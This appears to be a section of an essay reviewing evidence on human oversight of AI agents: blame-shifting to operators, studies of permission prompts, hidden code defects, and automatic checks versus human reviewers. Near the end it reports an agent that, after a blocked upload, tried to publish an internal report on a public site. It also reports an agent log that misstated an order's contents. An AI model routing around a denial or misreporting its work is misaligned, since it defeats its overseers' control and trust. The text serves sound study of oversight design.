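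Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US federal and state plans for government AI, but doubts that it is enough to keep agencies accountable.

### Who takes the blame?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because a person is nominally checking them, and they shift blame from agencies and vendors to the staff who use the algorithms.

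The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

The officer blamed for the failed termination of Theseus fits this description well. Much of the blame belonged to the people who designed his role, because it failed the third question. The Nogales pilot fits less well, because he had time to read a checklist that would have prevented his mistake. Elish's idea is a useful warning about who tends to be blamed, but it does not show that every operator who is blamed is free of fault.

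### How well do people supervise AI?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to take actions, such as editing files or sending email. Many ask a person to approve an action before they take it. Several studies from 2026 measured how well people review these requests.

Anthropic ran an experiment on human oversight of its own coding agent, Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one ordinary permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers rejected only 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automatic check blocked 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

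Anthropic's totals also make it possible to work out how the testers did on the commands that the automatic check missed:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 85 percent of the commands that the check blocked (800 of 937) and 95 percent of those it allowed (110 of 116). Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so a human reviewer added almost nothing to the automatic check in this experiment.

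People doing their own work might do better than the testers, who had no project to protect and faced no bad consequences if they approved the command. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that lets its product run with fewer interruptions. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and their decline over a session is what we would expect from vigilance research.

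People without a software background did better at judging everyday actions, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action approved 40 percent of the 7. One of these was a phone call to confirm a flight, which 88 percent allowed and many people might welcome. Without that call, the approval rate was 32 percent, but about a third of participants let the agent read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet.

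Yan expected standing rules to help, but people who set them let through about 60 percent of the unrequested actions. Most of their rules only told the agent to ask, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the people who set rules separately, after the initial random assignment.

#### Confident and wrong

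Errors are harder to catch when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code for some tasks had a defect that the automated checks available to participants did not detect. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, so programming skill seemed to help, but experience with AI agents did not. This supports Bainbridge's view that supervisors need the skills of the job itself, not just practice at supervising.

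A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. More encouragingly, participants fixed 28 percent of defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out. Some of that improvement may be familiarity with the task, but it is also consistent with rehearsal and feedback helping.

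#### What helped?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which better information reduced mistakes. The experiment involved actions that look harmless by themselves. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the approval prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

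Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 960 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

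The facts came from a separate recorder that logged the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, rearranging them, may have helped, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers found the two fullest prompts much more demanding than the short description.

A clearer display can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested ways of showing what a web-browsing agent had done. The final design helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

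One participant asked the agent to add two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. As with the DASH altitude readout, only an independent check, in this case of the basket itself, would have shown whether the log was correct.

Ordinary permission prompts often lack even this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

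Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work. The experiments show that approval can fail badly, but their percentages don't estimate how often it fails in offices.

### Where does the comparison with aircraft break down?

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) expects the problems of automation to carry over to AI and get worse. The paper lists five ironies. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, described the ChatGPT of early 2023, but much of it is out of date for later systems. The other four do not depend on AI being weak. As a system becomes more capable, people find it harder to understand how it works, compensate for its mistakes, and see its limits and biases. As it communicates more naturally, they lose the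 cues they would use to judge whether to trust it.

Endsley also cites a review of 37 studies that found very little relationship between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. A supervisor whose awareness is poor may therefore not realize that they need to look harder, which is consistent with the confident programmers who missed hidden defects.

But an aircraft is in some ways much easier to supervise than an AI agent. Its pitch, speed and altitude each have a true value that a second sensor can check, and engineers know roughly when its wings will stall. A report or program may have no single correct version. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent was working. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that nobody can list everything a flexible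 agent might do, so testing before release cannot cover it all.

Another difference is how much each person has to oversee. A Predator crew watched one aircraft. With Hossain's best display, which took 33 seconds per prompt, a user who received 200 permission prompts in a session would spend about 1 hour and 50 minutes reviewing them. With the simplest prompt, which took 16 seconds, the reviews would take 54 minutes, but the user would approve more than half of the unsafe actions. An organisation running many agents would soon need more reviewers than the number of workers the agents had replaced.

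Agents can also find a way around a refusal. An interlock on a fuel valve works because the aircraft has no other way to close the valve, but an agent may be able to reach the same result by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines what "deny" means in that case. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. The rule therefore has to prohibit the outcome (publishing the report) as well as the particular action.

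Supervision can change the system being supervised. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals could teach a model that its mistakes are acceptable. A Predator's autopilot did not learn from its pilots, so the accident record contains no evidence about this problem.

Other differences favour AI. A coding agent can wait at a prompt overnight, while an aircraft with a stopped engine keeps descending. Users can often undo an agent's actions, for example by restoring an old version of a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible, so that people can focus on the irreversible ones. Software is also cheaper to test than a flight termination system. A developer can run an automatic check on thousands of dangerous commands, though the test is only useful if they resemble real ones.

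### Better supervision, or less reliance on it?

Mitchell and colleagues think that companies can make oversight work if they treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They want developers to add pauses at important decisions and displays that help people regain awareness, and employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. Endsley would have developers test the person and the AI together before use, and again whenever the AI changes. These are a position paper and a review, so neither tests all these measures together, but Hossain's results show that design can make a large difference, with unsafe approvals falling by more than half between the worst prompt and the best.

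Even so, reviewers with the best prompt approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues got a larger reduction by having their recorder block actions automatically. For one agent, the share of attempts that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with little disruption to legitimate work. Together with Anthropic's experiment, this is good evidence that for frequent, routine approvals, safety should come mainly from automatic checks and limits on what the agent can reach.

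Automatic checks also miss some errors. Anthropic's experiment used planted dangerous commands, so it did not test whether the check misses the kinds of mistakes Claude tends to make. If the agent and the check share a weakness, they could fail together, as the autopilot and attitude display did on Perseus-A. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

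People may also be more useful when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. The two rates are not directly comparable, since a plan has more to disagree with and a user may reject it over taste. But users' knowledge of what they want matters most when they review a plan, and an automatic check cannot supply that knowledge. Experienced users already seem to be moving toward this kind of oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's data that they approve fewer steps individually than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent.

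A decision that fails the four-question test needs a safeguard other than a human supervisor. If none exists, Bainbridge's advice about dangerous plants applies, which was not to build them. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then review the case. US Customs and Border Protection could not have met that standard in 2006 because it had neither a full safety assessment nor a simulator.
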